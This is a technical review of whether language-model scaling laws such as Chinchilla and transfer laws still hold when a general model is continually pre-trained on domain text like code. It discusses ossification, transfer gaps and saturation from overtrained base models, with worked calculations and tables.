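# Do scaling laws hold when a general language model is continually pre-trained on one specialised domain?

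## What scaling laws predict, and what changes when training starts from an existing model

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to estimate how well a much larger model would perform before training it. The standard laws describe training from scratch, which starts with random numbers. But an organisation that wants a model for law, medicine, finance or code often takes an existing general model and continues training it on text from that field, which is called continual pre-training. Forecasts would be just as useful here, because the organisation has to decide how much specialised text to gather and how large a model to start from. It is less clear whether the from-scratch formulas are still accurate in this setting, and the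 answer depends a good deal on which part of the formula is being considered.

### Loss and power laws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After each batch of training text, an optimiser slightly changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, usually billions of them) so that the tokens that actually followed become more probable. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.3 means that the model gave the true token a probability of about one in ten, on a geometric average. Validation loss is this loss measured on text held out of training, and lower is better.

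Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls along a power law as models grow. With plenty of data, loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. This factor was the same for small and large models, which makes the power law useful for forecasting. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line that can be extended to predict the loss of larger models. The exponent, here 0.076, is the steepness of the line.

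### The Chinchilla law and the best split of a budget

The form in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent every pattern, and the third is the loss added by too little training. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that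 the law is meant for runs in which every token is new to the model. This condition matters for specialised fields, where text is scarce.

Parameters and tokens both cost computation. In the accounting of Kaplan and colleagues, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward through the network, about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice that. The total is 6N per token, and for a whole run

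C ≈ 6ND

with C in floating-point operations. A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between a larger model and more text. To find the best split, put D = C/(6N) into the law, so that the loss depends on N alone, and set the derivative to zero. The result is a balance condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for each quantity gives

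N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The compute-optimal allocation depends only on the two exponents and the ratio of A to B, not on E. If α and β are about equal, model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

The coefficients have an awkward history. The fit that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although their two other methods pointed to about 20 and they trained Chinchilla itself at 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure and refitted the formula. They traced the discrepancy to an optimiser that had stopped too early, along with rounding in the printed values. Their own fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which brings the advice back to about 20 tokens per parameter.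 (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling (2025)* later perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found the advice robust.)

Take a budget of 10^21 operations. With the refitted coefficients G comes to 0.120, the exponent on C/6 for model size is 0.513, and the optimum is a model of 2.78 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens, or 21.6 tokens per parameter. Here it is next to a smaller and a larger model at the same cost:

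| Parameters N | Tokens D | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion | 167 billion | 0.357 | 0.164 | 2.338 |
| 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 0.250 | 0.238 | 2.306 |
| 7.0 billion | 23.8 billion | 0.182 | 0.334 | 2.332 |

Hoffmann and colleagues used a different method and estimated an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters for this budget. They trained a model of roughly that size and one of 4.74 billion parameters with equal compute, and the smaller one performed better. In the table, though, loss changes little near the optimal size. A model two and a half times too large increases the loss by 0.027, about one percent. With ten times the budget, the optimal model grows 3.3-fold, its data grows 3.1-fold, and the predicted loss falls to 2.14.

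### What a base model changes

Continual pre-training keeps the same next-token objective and usually runs for billions of tokens. It starts from a base model that its developers trained for D1 tokens on a general corpus, meaning broad text such as web pages and books. The second stage adds D2 tokens, and the domain share r is the fraction of these that comes from the domain corpus. At r = 1 the training is domain-only. Below that, the rest is usually replay, which is general text mixed back in to limit forgetting. Forgetting here means a rise in general-text loss or a fall in general test scores. *DACP (2025)*, a project on summarising phone conversations, combined 25 billion domain tokens with 25 billion replay tokens, so r was 0.5. *The Finetuner's Fallacy (2026)* describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, but Thede and Chen (2026) object in *Replay on Demand*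 that its usual form, a fixed mixture, takes no account of what the model is losing at a given moment.

The Chinchilla formula doesn't fit as it stands when training starts from an existing model. If D2 replaces D, the data term goes to infinity as D2 goes to zero, but a real base model has a finite, often low, loss on legal or medical text before training on any domain tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that a model's loss on other kinds of text was higher than its loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, and that the two fell in step, so general training also lowers the loss on domain text. Any law for the second stage has to account for that head start, for instance by counting it as extra domain tokens (the "effective data transferred") or by including the starting loss as a separate term.

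The base model has already been trained, using about 6·N·D1 operations, so adapting it takes only a further 6·N·D2. A crude calculation shows how this changes the allocation rule. It treats domain text as no different from general text, so that the refitted law applies with D = D1 + D2. Suppose two base models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, have each been trained on a trillion tokens. The budget of 10^21 operations would train the small one on 167 billion further tokens or the large one on 21 billion, with predicted losses of 2.25 and 2.07 respectively. Under these assumptions the largest available model is always best, so there is no longer an optimal balance between model size and training tokens.

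The same calculation predicts that those 21 billion extra tokens would lower the large model's loss by less than 0.001, which would not justify the expense of training on them. Continual pre-training therefore makes sense only if domain tokens lower domain loss much more than general tokens do. A scaling law for continual pre-training would need to capture how much more, and whether the advantage depends on N or D1.

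Training from scratch allows any N, but a family of released models comes in a handful of sizes, which may not include the formula's 2.78 billion. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, has also usually decayed to a small value by the end of general training. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found that it has to go up again for the model to adapt well, so the loss curve for continual pre-training isn't a smooth continuation of the one for general training.

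The training text also changes. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish weak shifts, such as from one English web corpus to another, from strong ones, such as from English to German. They used 5 percent replay for weak shifts and 25 percent for strong ones. The Chinchilla law has a single loss and a single kind of token, but after a shift there are two validation losses to follow, one on the domain and one on general text, and they can move in opposite directions.

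### Exponents differ between kinds of text even from scratch

The fitted exponents can differ between kinds of training data, so a scaling law can hold under continual pre-training without reproducing 0.35 and 0.37. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models from scratch on program code, from 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla form. They got α = 0.4853 for parameters and β = 0.2983 for tokens. With these exponents, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 29 percent, compared with 21 percent in the refitted Chinchilla law. Doubling the tokens reduces the data term by 19 percent, compared with 22 percent.

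Luo and colleagues call code "a more data-hungry regime", and they tested this with larger training runs that each used 5.36 × 10^21 operations. A model trained on about 150 tokens per parameter reached a loss of 0.2538. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for prose, the loss was 0.2568, about 1.2 percent higher. At 424 tokens per parameter, it was 0.2585.

Scaling also differs between programming languages. A separate paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), reports 420 training runs across seven languages with one architecture. Python had the largest exponents and the highest irreducible loss, while Rust, which has stricter syntax, had smaller exponents. The mix of general training data seems to matter too. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) found that leaving code or mathematics out of pre-training lowers the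 data exponent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If that is right, two base models of equal size could improve at different rates on the same domain because their earlier training data differed.

Researchers disagree about whether the exponents depend on the data. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general mechanisms in the network fix both α and β near one third, and that the data changes only the coefficients. They note that the two published estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of that value, and that fixed exponents fit three families of models well. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead ties data-limited scaling to two measurable properties of the text. The code results favour the second view, since 0.4853 is far from one third, but they are less certain than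 they seem. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained on GitHub code and found that the optimal model size grows as C^0.53, close to their result for general text. The exponents of Luo and colleagues imply C^0.38, so the two studies disagree even about whether model size or data should grow faster.

Scaling-law exponents are hard to estimate precisely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for alternative coefficients that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Luo and colleagues' estimates of the irreducible loss of code also depend on the formula used. The same 117 runs give 0.2193 with the Chinchilla form and zero with the Farseer law, a richer formula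 in which the data exponent varies with model size. If a study finds a different exponent after continual pre-training, the difference may come from the base model, from an effect of the domain that would also appear when training from scratch, or from choosing one of several sets of coefficients that fit about equally well. Only a from-scratch run on the same domain text can distinguish the first two explanations.

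### Four tests

"Do scaling laws hold?" is then really several questions, and continual pre-training could pass on one and fail on another.

The weakest test, of *form*, is whether domain loss still falls as a power law in domain tokens, down to some floor, when the base model is fixed. A formula with a few free coefficients can fit many smooth curves, so a pass means little unless rival formulas had a fair chance. The additive form isn't exact even for models trained from scratch. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the form's errors reach several percent where N and D are most out of balance, and that raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k removes most of the bias. One such imbalance occurs in overtrained models, which are trained on far more tokens than is optimal for their size, so some misfit would be unsurprising when training starts from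 one.

The test of *exponents* is stricter. It requires α and β to match their values in from-scratch training on the same domain text, so that the base model changes only the coefficients or supplies a head start. If the exponents change, the value of the base model grows or shrinks as D2 increases, and a comparison at one data size won't carry over to another.

The law is supposed to inform decisions about *allocation*. For someone adapting a released model, the test is whether the compute-optimal rule picks the right model size for a given compute budget, 6·N·D2. The toy calculation above gives some reason to doubt that it does. A laboratory that runs both training stages must also choose how to divide its tokens between D1 and D2, and the original law has no term for that choice.

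The last test is *extrapolation*, which checks whether coefficients fitted on small runs predict larger runs left out of the fit. For models trained from scratch, these predictions can be very accurate. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, used runs of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent, although that model was only 1.7 times the size of the largest one used in the fit. Over larger jumps in size, the choice of formula can matter. On held-out models of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, Videau and colleagues measured an average error of 5.2 percent for the additive law and 0.7 percent for their own, but on a second set of runs the errors were similar, at 2.5 and 2.3 percent. Studies of two-stage training have begun to test extrapolation in the same way. For example, *Optimal Splitting of Language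 Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fits on models below 2.7 billion parameters and tests at 2.7 billion.

Such percentages make a law look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they are fractions of the total loss, and most of that loss is irreducible. In the worked example, size and data together account for only 0.49 of 2.31. An error of one percent is 0.023, nearly as much as the loss added by choosing a model two and a half times too large. For continual pre-training, it is fairer to compare the error with the drop in loss that the second stage produces. If domain training lowers a model's loss by two percent, a formula that predicted no change would be off by only about two percent.

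## Experiments with a from-scratch control

The most direct way to measure what general pre-training contributes is to train two models of equal size on the same domain corpus, one starting from random parameters and the other already trained on general text. If both runs use suitable settings, the difference in their domain loss is the contribution of general pre-training. Repeating the comparison at many model sizes shows how that contribution scales.

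Most later work on the question builds on *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), who used Python code as the domain. They trained one group of models on Python alone and pre-trained two other groups first, one on natural language and one on an equal mix of natural language and code in other programming languages. Model size and dataset size each spanned four orders of magnitude, and the Python came from a corpus of 22 billion characters. They call the second stage fine-tuning, but it uses the ordinary next-token objective on plain domain text, so it is continual pre-training with r = 1, often on very little data. They trained every model until its loss on held-out code stopped improving, which took between one and ten passes through the larger datasets. Their data variable D_F is therefore the size of the domain dataset in characters, whereas D2 counts the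 tokens a model processes.

With a fixed amount of Python training data, adding parameters to the from-scratch models brought no improvement beyond a certain size. The pre-trained models kept improving with size on the same data, though more slowly than when data was plentiful.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues measured the advantage of pre-training in units of data. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the amount of Python beyond D_F characters that a from-scratch model would need to match the loss of a pre-trained model of the same size trained on D_F characters. For a model of 40 million parameters with 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about a thousand times D_F.

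When domain data was scarce, a simple power law described the results:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

For transfer from text to Python, k = 1.9 × 10^4, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. These exponents determine how much data pre-training saves, and are not the same quantities as the α and β in the Chinchilla law. N excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. The table applies the transfer law to a model with a billion parameters, near the top of the range in the experiments.

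| Earlier training | Python data D_F | Transferred D_T | D_T / D_F | (D_F + D_T) / D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 million | 1.38 billion | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Text | 1 billion | 2.08 billion | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Text and other code | 100 million | 3.24 billion | 32 | 33 |
| Text and other code | 1 billion | 4.04 billion | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Ten times more Python raises the transfer from text by only half, so the multiplier on each character falls from about 14 to about 2. Hernandez and colleagues use D_T/D_F as the multiplier, which is accurate only when D_T is much larger than D_F. In the second row, the full ratio, (D_F + D_T)/D_F, is 3.1, about 50% higher than D_T/D_F.

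The law also holds only in a low-data regime, where D_F is at most a tenth of D(N), the amount of data with which a model of size N gets within one percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Hernandez and colleagues treat 300 million characters as low-data in their compute comparison, so the example with 100 million is well within the regime. A billion characters qualifies only if D(N) is at least ten billion for this model. Their estimate of D(N) is noisy, and D_T is no longer much larger than D_F at that point, so the second example is best treated as near the edge of the regime. If extended further, the law makes D_T equal to D_F at about 2.4 billion characters, which is less than a billion tokens at three or four characters per token. Most continual pre-training uses more data than this, so the best-known law of transfer covers mainly the early part of training.

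In this regime, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as using a hundred times as much domain data. The larger model multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and the extra data multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3. Equal effective data also means roughly equal loss here, because from-scratch models that are short of data reach about the same loss whatever their size. For example, the law gives 0.20 billion effective characters for a model of 100 million parameters with 300,000 characters of Python. A model ten times larger would have 0.48 billion, and the original model with a hundred times the data would have 0.49 billion.

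This exchange rate doesn't hold for larger datasets. If the same small model starts with 100 million characters, making the model ten times larger gives about 1.5 billion effective characters. Increasing the data a hundredfold would give 10 billion real characters, before counting any transfer.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the exponent β depends on the architecture and the target text, because it was 0.38 after both kinds of pre-training. The exponent α fell from 0.18 to 0.096 when the pre-training included other programming languages, and they interpret a smaller α as a sign that the pre-training text is closer to the target text. Two pre-training mixtures and one target are weak evidence for either interpretation. To check whether stray Python in the general text could explain the transfer, they added Python equal to 0.3 percent of that text. If stray Python had been the whole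 explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from prose.

The paper's evidence on the four tests is more limited than its clean fits suggest. Hernandez and colleagues found the formula by trying several ways of plotting the data until the lines came out straight, and they didn't test it on larger models held out of the fit. The formula is also less accurate than the plots make it look. For the 40-million-parameter example above, it gives a multiplier of about 475, while the measured value is about 1,000. The researchers also could not fit a satisfactory law to the from-scratch Python runs, so there are no from-scratch loss exponents to compare with those of the pre-trained models. The results show that the benefit of pre-training follows a power law when data is scarce, but not whether pre-training changes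 the exponents of the loss itself.

### Ossification

The smallest pre-trained models ended up worse than the from-scratch ones when Python was abundant. For one-million-parameter models, this happened with datasets of more than about 100 million characters. At that point, the transfer law still predicts that pre-training adds another 100 million characters of effective data. The law cannot describe the reversal because it is a product of positive quantities, so the effective data it predicts is never negative.

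Hernandez and colleagues called the effect ossification, the idea being that pre-training leaves the parameters in a configuration from which they no longer adapt well. The small models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). This fits the intuition that someone with unlimited domain data should train only on that data. If the effect held for large models, it would matter a great deal for continual pre-training.

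"Scaling Laws for Transfer" reports caveats that leave its ossification result very uncertain. It took its training settings from earlier work on training natural-language models from scratch and did not tune them for fine-tuning or for code. A few other learning rates brought no improvement, but they were tried only for larger models on small datasets, whereas ossification appeared in small models on large datasets. The paper says that better tuning might prevent ossification in the small models and that large models might behave differently. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The loss curves nearly coincide when data is abundant, so a tiny difference in loss translates into a large difference in effective data.

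The length of the earlier training is another possible cause. The general text came to 24 billion characters, or about six billion tokens at four characters each. A single pass would give a one-million-parameter model about 6,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that the Chinchilla analysis recommends, so the ossified models may have been extremely overtrained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that long training on general web data can degrade later fine-tuning, and there is separate evidence that second-stage tokens help less the longer the base model has been trained. This need not mean that longer earlier training eventually gives worse results. In one set of runs with up to 200 tokens per parameter, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found no significant crossover between the curves for shorter and longer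 earlier training.

### Later tests of the reversal

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up led by the same first author, examined repetition in the general text. The researchers pre-trained models on text that was 90 percent repeated, using the number of repeats that did the most damage, and then trained them on fresh Python. These models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, by an amount equivalent to a 1.6-fold cut in parameters. Pre-training on unique text did not cause this harm. Repetition can therefore produce ossification, at least under extreme conditions, but the researchers rate the evidence that it explains the original effect as only moderate.

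The largest direct comparison points the other way. In *Code Llama* (2023), Meta's researchers continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had already seen two trillion tokens, on 500 billion more, of which 85 percent were code. They also trained an identical model from scratch on the same mix. At the end, the from-scratch model had only reached the loss that the continued model had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still growing. (A growing gap in tokens doesn't require a growing gap in loss. As a loss curve flattens, each further improvement costs more tokens.)

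In the terms of the transfer law, D_T was about 240 billion tokens when D_F was about 260 billion. For that model size and D_F, the 2021 formula gives a transfer of about 5 billion tokens, assuming three characters per token, which is some fifty times too little. The formula could not be expected to work here, because the setting is far outside the low-data regime. Llama 2's earlier training also included 80 billion tokens of code, which accounts for part of the head start. Still, it is hard to reconcile the formula's prediction of almost no remaining benefit with the large benefit observed just by adjusting a coefficient. The formula probably needs terms for the amount and content of the earlier training, which the 2021 version lacks.

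When the "domain" is a language, models trained from scratch do overtake continually pre-trained ones at moderate size. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual base, for each of eight languages. The models with the multilingual start were better at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison gives both models equal compute in the target language and does not count the compute used to train the base model.

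From runs at several sizes, Longpre and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach the crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since compute is 6ND, where D is the number of tokens, the tokens needed grow as N^0.65. A pre-trained model ten times larger therefore stays ahead of its from-scratch control for about 4.5 times as many tokens. They print two different constants for the compute formula. At 2 billion parameters, the smaller constant, about 1.11 million, gives 206 billion tokens, which fits the measured range, while the larger would give 1.9 trillion.

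With the smaller constant, a 7-billion-parameter model should lose its advantage after about 470 billion tokens. The Code Llama comparison ran to 500 billion tokens without any sign of this. Longpre and colleagues warn that the crossover would move with the base model's data mixture and length of training, and they do not explain why it happens. Their multilingual base gave English 5 percent of its training and each of the other languages 1.4 percent, so a crossover may occur partly because the base was weak in the target language. In both the language and the Python results, small models lose the benefit sooner.

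Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found an effect in the same direction in a different experiment. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each, so one cycle took 40 billion tokens. After every cycle they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. The 5- and 12-million-parameter models began to learn Vietnamese more slowly right after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model began to slow only after the seventh cycle, or about 280 billion tokens. The slowdown began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size.

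Two details make this stronger evidence of ossification. The researchers reset the optimiser before each task, so the decline came from the parameters and not from stale optimiser settings. They also saw the decline when all the languages were mixed throughout, so it doesn't depend on abrupt changes of text. But they compared each model only with its own first-cycle performance, not with a model trained from scratch on Vietnamese. A model that adapts more slowly than it used to could still be well ahead of one trained from scratch.

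Ossification is therefore a poor default assumption when adapting a model of several billion parameters. The evidence for it is strongest in tiny models or after very long training, and the clearest test on code at 7 billion parameters found a persistent benefit from starting with a pre-trained model. But that test covers only one domain and one base model, and the language crossovers suggest that the benefit may not last indefinitely.

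### The transfer gap

The pre-trained models behind the 2021 law all used the same general corpus, so the law can't show how much additional general pre-training helps. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) varied the amount of general pre-training while holding model size fixed. Barnett used 15 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, covering 0.54 to 299 billion tokens of pre-training. He trained each checkpoint to convergence on 10 amounts of text from each of five datasets, for 750 runs in all. Even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on half a billion tokens, so this is not a strict from-scratch comparison, and the zero-pre-training end of the curve is an extrapolation.

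The fitted law comes from earlier work on image classifiers:

L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of general pre-training steps, each of about 2.1 million tokens, and f is the number of domain tokens. More pre-training shrinks A·p^(−α) towards zero but doesn't change G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. For a given amount of domain text, G·f^(−β) is the part of the loss above E that no amount of general pre-training can remove.

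| Dataset | Gap G | 95% interval for G | Exponent β | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.86 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.95 to 1.98 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Fictional biographies | 2.57 | 2.34 to 3.05 | 0.123 | 0.54 |

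The gap can help in deciding whether to pay for more pre-training or more domain data. For the final checkpoint with 1,100 domain tokens, the fitted law predicts that unlimited further pre-training would lower the loss on the fictional biographies, which GPT-3.5 wrote about characters in an invented world, by 0.021. Doubling the biographies would lower it by 0.090. For the mathematics papers, unlimited pre-training would help more, lowering the loss by 0.027, compared with 0.005 from doubling the papers. This makes sense, since general text contains little about the invented characters but a good deal about how mathematicians write.

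The cat genome does not fit this pattern well. DNA is very different from English prose, yet its gap is the second smallest. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for the model to learn, as its high irreducible loss suggests. A file of random digits would also have a small gap, because a model would only need to learn that the digits are random. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model learned the domain during pre-training or that there was little to learn.

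Barnett doesn't pursue a related problem with the emails. They were part of Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is still at least as large as the genome's on the central estimates. G also depends on the size of the other fitted terms. On the biographies, a version of the law without the irreducible loss E predicted held-out runs just as well, with an error of 0.1264 in both cases. If the data can't show whether E is needed, they can't determine G very reliably either, and the narrow intervals in the table hold only if the formula is right.

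The experiment is more basically limited as a test of continual pre-training because its largest domain dataset was 1,100 tokens, a couple of pages of text, whereas continual pre-training uses billions. The formula also gives β the same value for every checkpoint, so it assumes, without testing, that earlier training doesn't change the domain-data exponent. It also rules out ossification by assumption, since more pre-training can only lower the predicted loss. Still, β varies from 0.059 to 0.228 between datasets, whereas the pre-training exponent α stays between 0.61 and 0.76. If a similar pattern holds at larger scales, an exponent measured on one domain would be a poor predictor of the exponent on another.

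Barnett studies the gap partly to forecast which kinds of work AI will automate. Where data for a task is scarce, as in robotics, the gap from cheap, abundant data might determine how hard the task is to master. Barnett proposes measuring the gap across many tasks to estimate their relative difficulty, but considers it premature to draw firm conclusions about automation from so little data, and does not rank jobs or predict dates. The fit also leaves out model size, because Barnett had too little computing power to include it. Barnett speculates that larger models have smaller gaps, which would make today's measurements too pessimistic.

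## Experiments that vary how long the base model was trained

Barnett's law gives every checkpoint the same domain-data exponent, so it cannot show whether a long-trained base model learns from domain text more slowly than a short-trained one. The question matters because developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens, and other people adapt those models. Liew and Kato tested this with over 450 runs in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text for different numbers of tokens, then continued training each one on code or mathematics. The largest model received at most 74 billion tokens of web text, about 70 tokens per parameter.

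### An exponent that shrinks

The law that they fitted to the domain loss is

L = A · D1^(−α1) · D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) + E

For any one base model, D1 is constant, so the loss follows an ordinary power law in D2 above a floor E. The exponent is α2 − α3·log D1 (natural logarithm), so each tenfold increase in earlier training lowers it by 2.3·α3. Earlier training still lowers the loss through the factor D1^(−α1). A base model trained for longer therefore starts from a lower loss but improves more slowly, an effect Liew and Kato call saturation.

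The formula follows from two conditions: the loss above the floor should be a power law in D2 for every base model, and a power law in D1 for every amount of domain data. The second condition also matched their measurements. Taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α1·log D1 − α2·log D2 + α3·log D1·log D2

The last term, the interaction, is the only addition that lets the lines for different base models have different slopes while keeping every line straight. It comes from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025), on copying parts of a trained model to build a larger one in which a router chooses which copies to use. Overtrained models were harder to reuse in that work too.

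Liew and Kato compared this law with three alternatives: a sum of separate terms for D1 and D2, a product without the interaction, and a hybrid of the two. They scored each by leaving out one measurement at a time and predicting it from the rest. The table gives the typical error, in thousandths, for two variants of the experiment. In one, they used replayed web text for a quarter of the second-stage tokens. In the other, they took the base model from the stable phase of training, before its learning rate had decayed.

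| Form of the law | 25% replay | Stable-phase start |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate terms | 4.65 | 4.32 |
| Hybrid | 2.22 | 2.37 |
| Product, no interaction | 2.22 | 2.37 |
| Product with interaction | 0.99 | 1.37 |

The hybrid is more flexible than the plain product but does no better. Including the interaction cuts the error by 42 to 56 percent. The comparison of functional forms is fair because they were fitted on equal terms and the score penalises overfitting. The stable-phase result also makes it unlikely that saturation is only a side effect of raising the learning rate again after it has decayed.

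The absolute differences are tiny, though. The interaction improves the predictions by about 0.001, and when Liew and Kato repeated some related runs with new random seeds, the loss changed by 0.001 to 0.006. Saturation shows up as a consistent pattern across many runs and would not be visible in just one or two. Its practical importance depends on how far the pattern extends beyond the runs tested.

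### Comparing the exponents with training from scratch

Liew and Kato then added model size as a separate term, B/N^β, and fitted the law to runs at six model sizes. To test extrapolation, they held out the tenth of the measurements with the lowest losses, and the law predicted these well. The coefficients below come from a later fit to all the data. They also fitted a Chinchilla-style law to models trained from scratch on the same code, which provides the baseline for the test of exponents.

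| Training on code | Data exponent | Size exponent β | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.113 | 0.234 | 27.29 | 0.105 |
| Continual | 0.126 − 0.001·log D1 | 0.238 | 27.23 | 0.105 |

The size term is almost the same in both fits, so on this evidence starting from a general model doesn't change how loss falls with model size. It does lower the data exponent below the from-scratch value once D1 exceeds about half a million tokens, as it would for any real base model. Continual pre-training therefore passes the exponent test for N but not for D2. The floors agree to three decimals, which separate fits would seldom do, so Liew and Kato may have used one value for both, and the match may not be independent evidence. The floor is also very low, and low floors go with small exponents, so the exponent of 0.113 isn't directly comparable with the 0.298 that Luo and colleagues found for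 code with a different floor.

The next table shows what the fitted law implies for three base models of equal size, each already trained on 10 billion tokens of code. For the base first trained on 10 billion general tokens, another 10 billion tokens of code would lower the loss by 0.032. The last column gives the extra code each base would need for the same reduction.

| Earlier training D1 | Effective exponent | Data term after 10 billion code tokens | Extra code for a gain of 0.032 |
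|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.103 | 0.466 | 10.0 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.098 | 0.415 | 12.7 billion |
| 10 trillion | 0.096 | 0.392 | 14.3 billion |

The base with a thousand times more general training needs 43 percent more code for the same improvement, but it is still the better model throughout. It needs much of that extra code because it has less loss left to remove. Cutting the data term by a tenth instead takes 2.8 times as much code for the first base and 3.0 times as much for the last, and this smaller difference is due to the exponent alone.

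Only the first row lies inside the range of the experiments. The printed α3 of 0.001 has only one significant digit, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and the exponent could fall by 0.003 to 0.010 between the first row and the last. Fits without a size term give very different values of α3, 0.004 for code and 0.017 for mathematics. The mathematics coefficients would bring the exponent to zero at a D1 of about 8 billion tokens, after which domain training would stop helping. That isn't credible, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

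The law also implies how to divide compute between model size and data in the second stage. With the coefficients for code, the best model size would grow as C^0.30 after 10 billion tokens of general training and C^0.29 after 10 trillion, compared with C^0.33 from scratch. Overtrained bases would therefore need somewhat more data and smaller models as compute budgets grow. Liew and Kato did not test this, and the form of their law gives a reason to doubt it. Like the Chinchilla formula, the law predicts an infinite loss at D2 = 0, so it overestimates the loss of large models given very little domain text. They accept the mismatch partly because the loss often rises at the start of the second stage, when the learning rate goes back up, and they found no single law that fitted both stages well. But because of the mismatch, the law can't be used to decide whether a developer with a small compute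 budget should simply adapt the largest model available.

### Can earlier training become a handicap?

If the exponent shrinks with D1, the curves for base models with shorter and longer training should eventually cross. In the logarithmic form, the effect of additional earlier training is −α1 + α3·log D2, which changes sign when D2 reaches e^(α1/α3). Beyond that point, the base model with less training would perform better.

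The crossing point is extremely sensitive to the coefficients. The code fit without a size term has α1 = 0.106 and α3 = 0.004, which puts the crossing at about 320 billion tokens of code. Rounding in α3 alone means it could be anywhere from 17 billion to 14 trillion tokens. The joint fit puts it beyond the size of any conceivable dataset.

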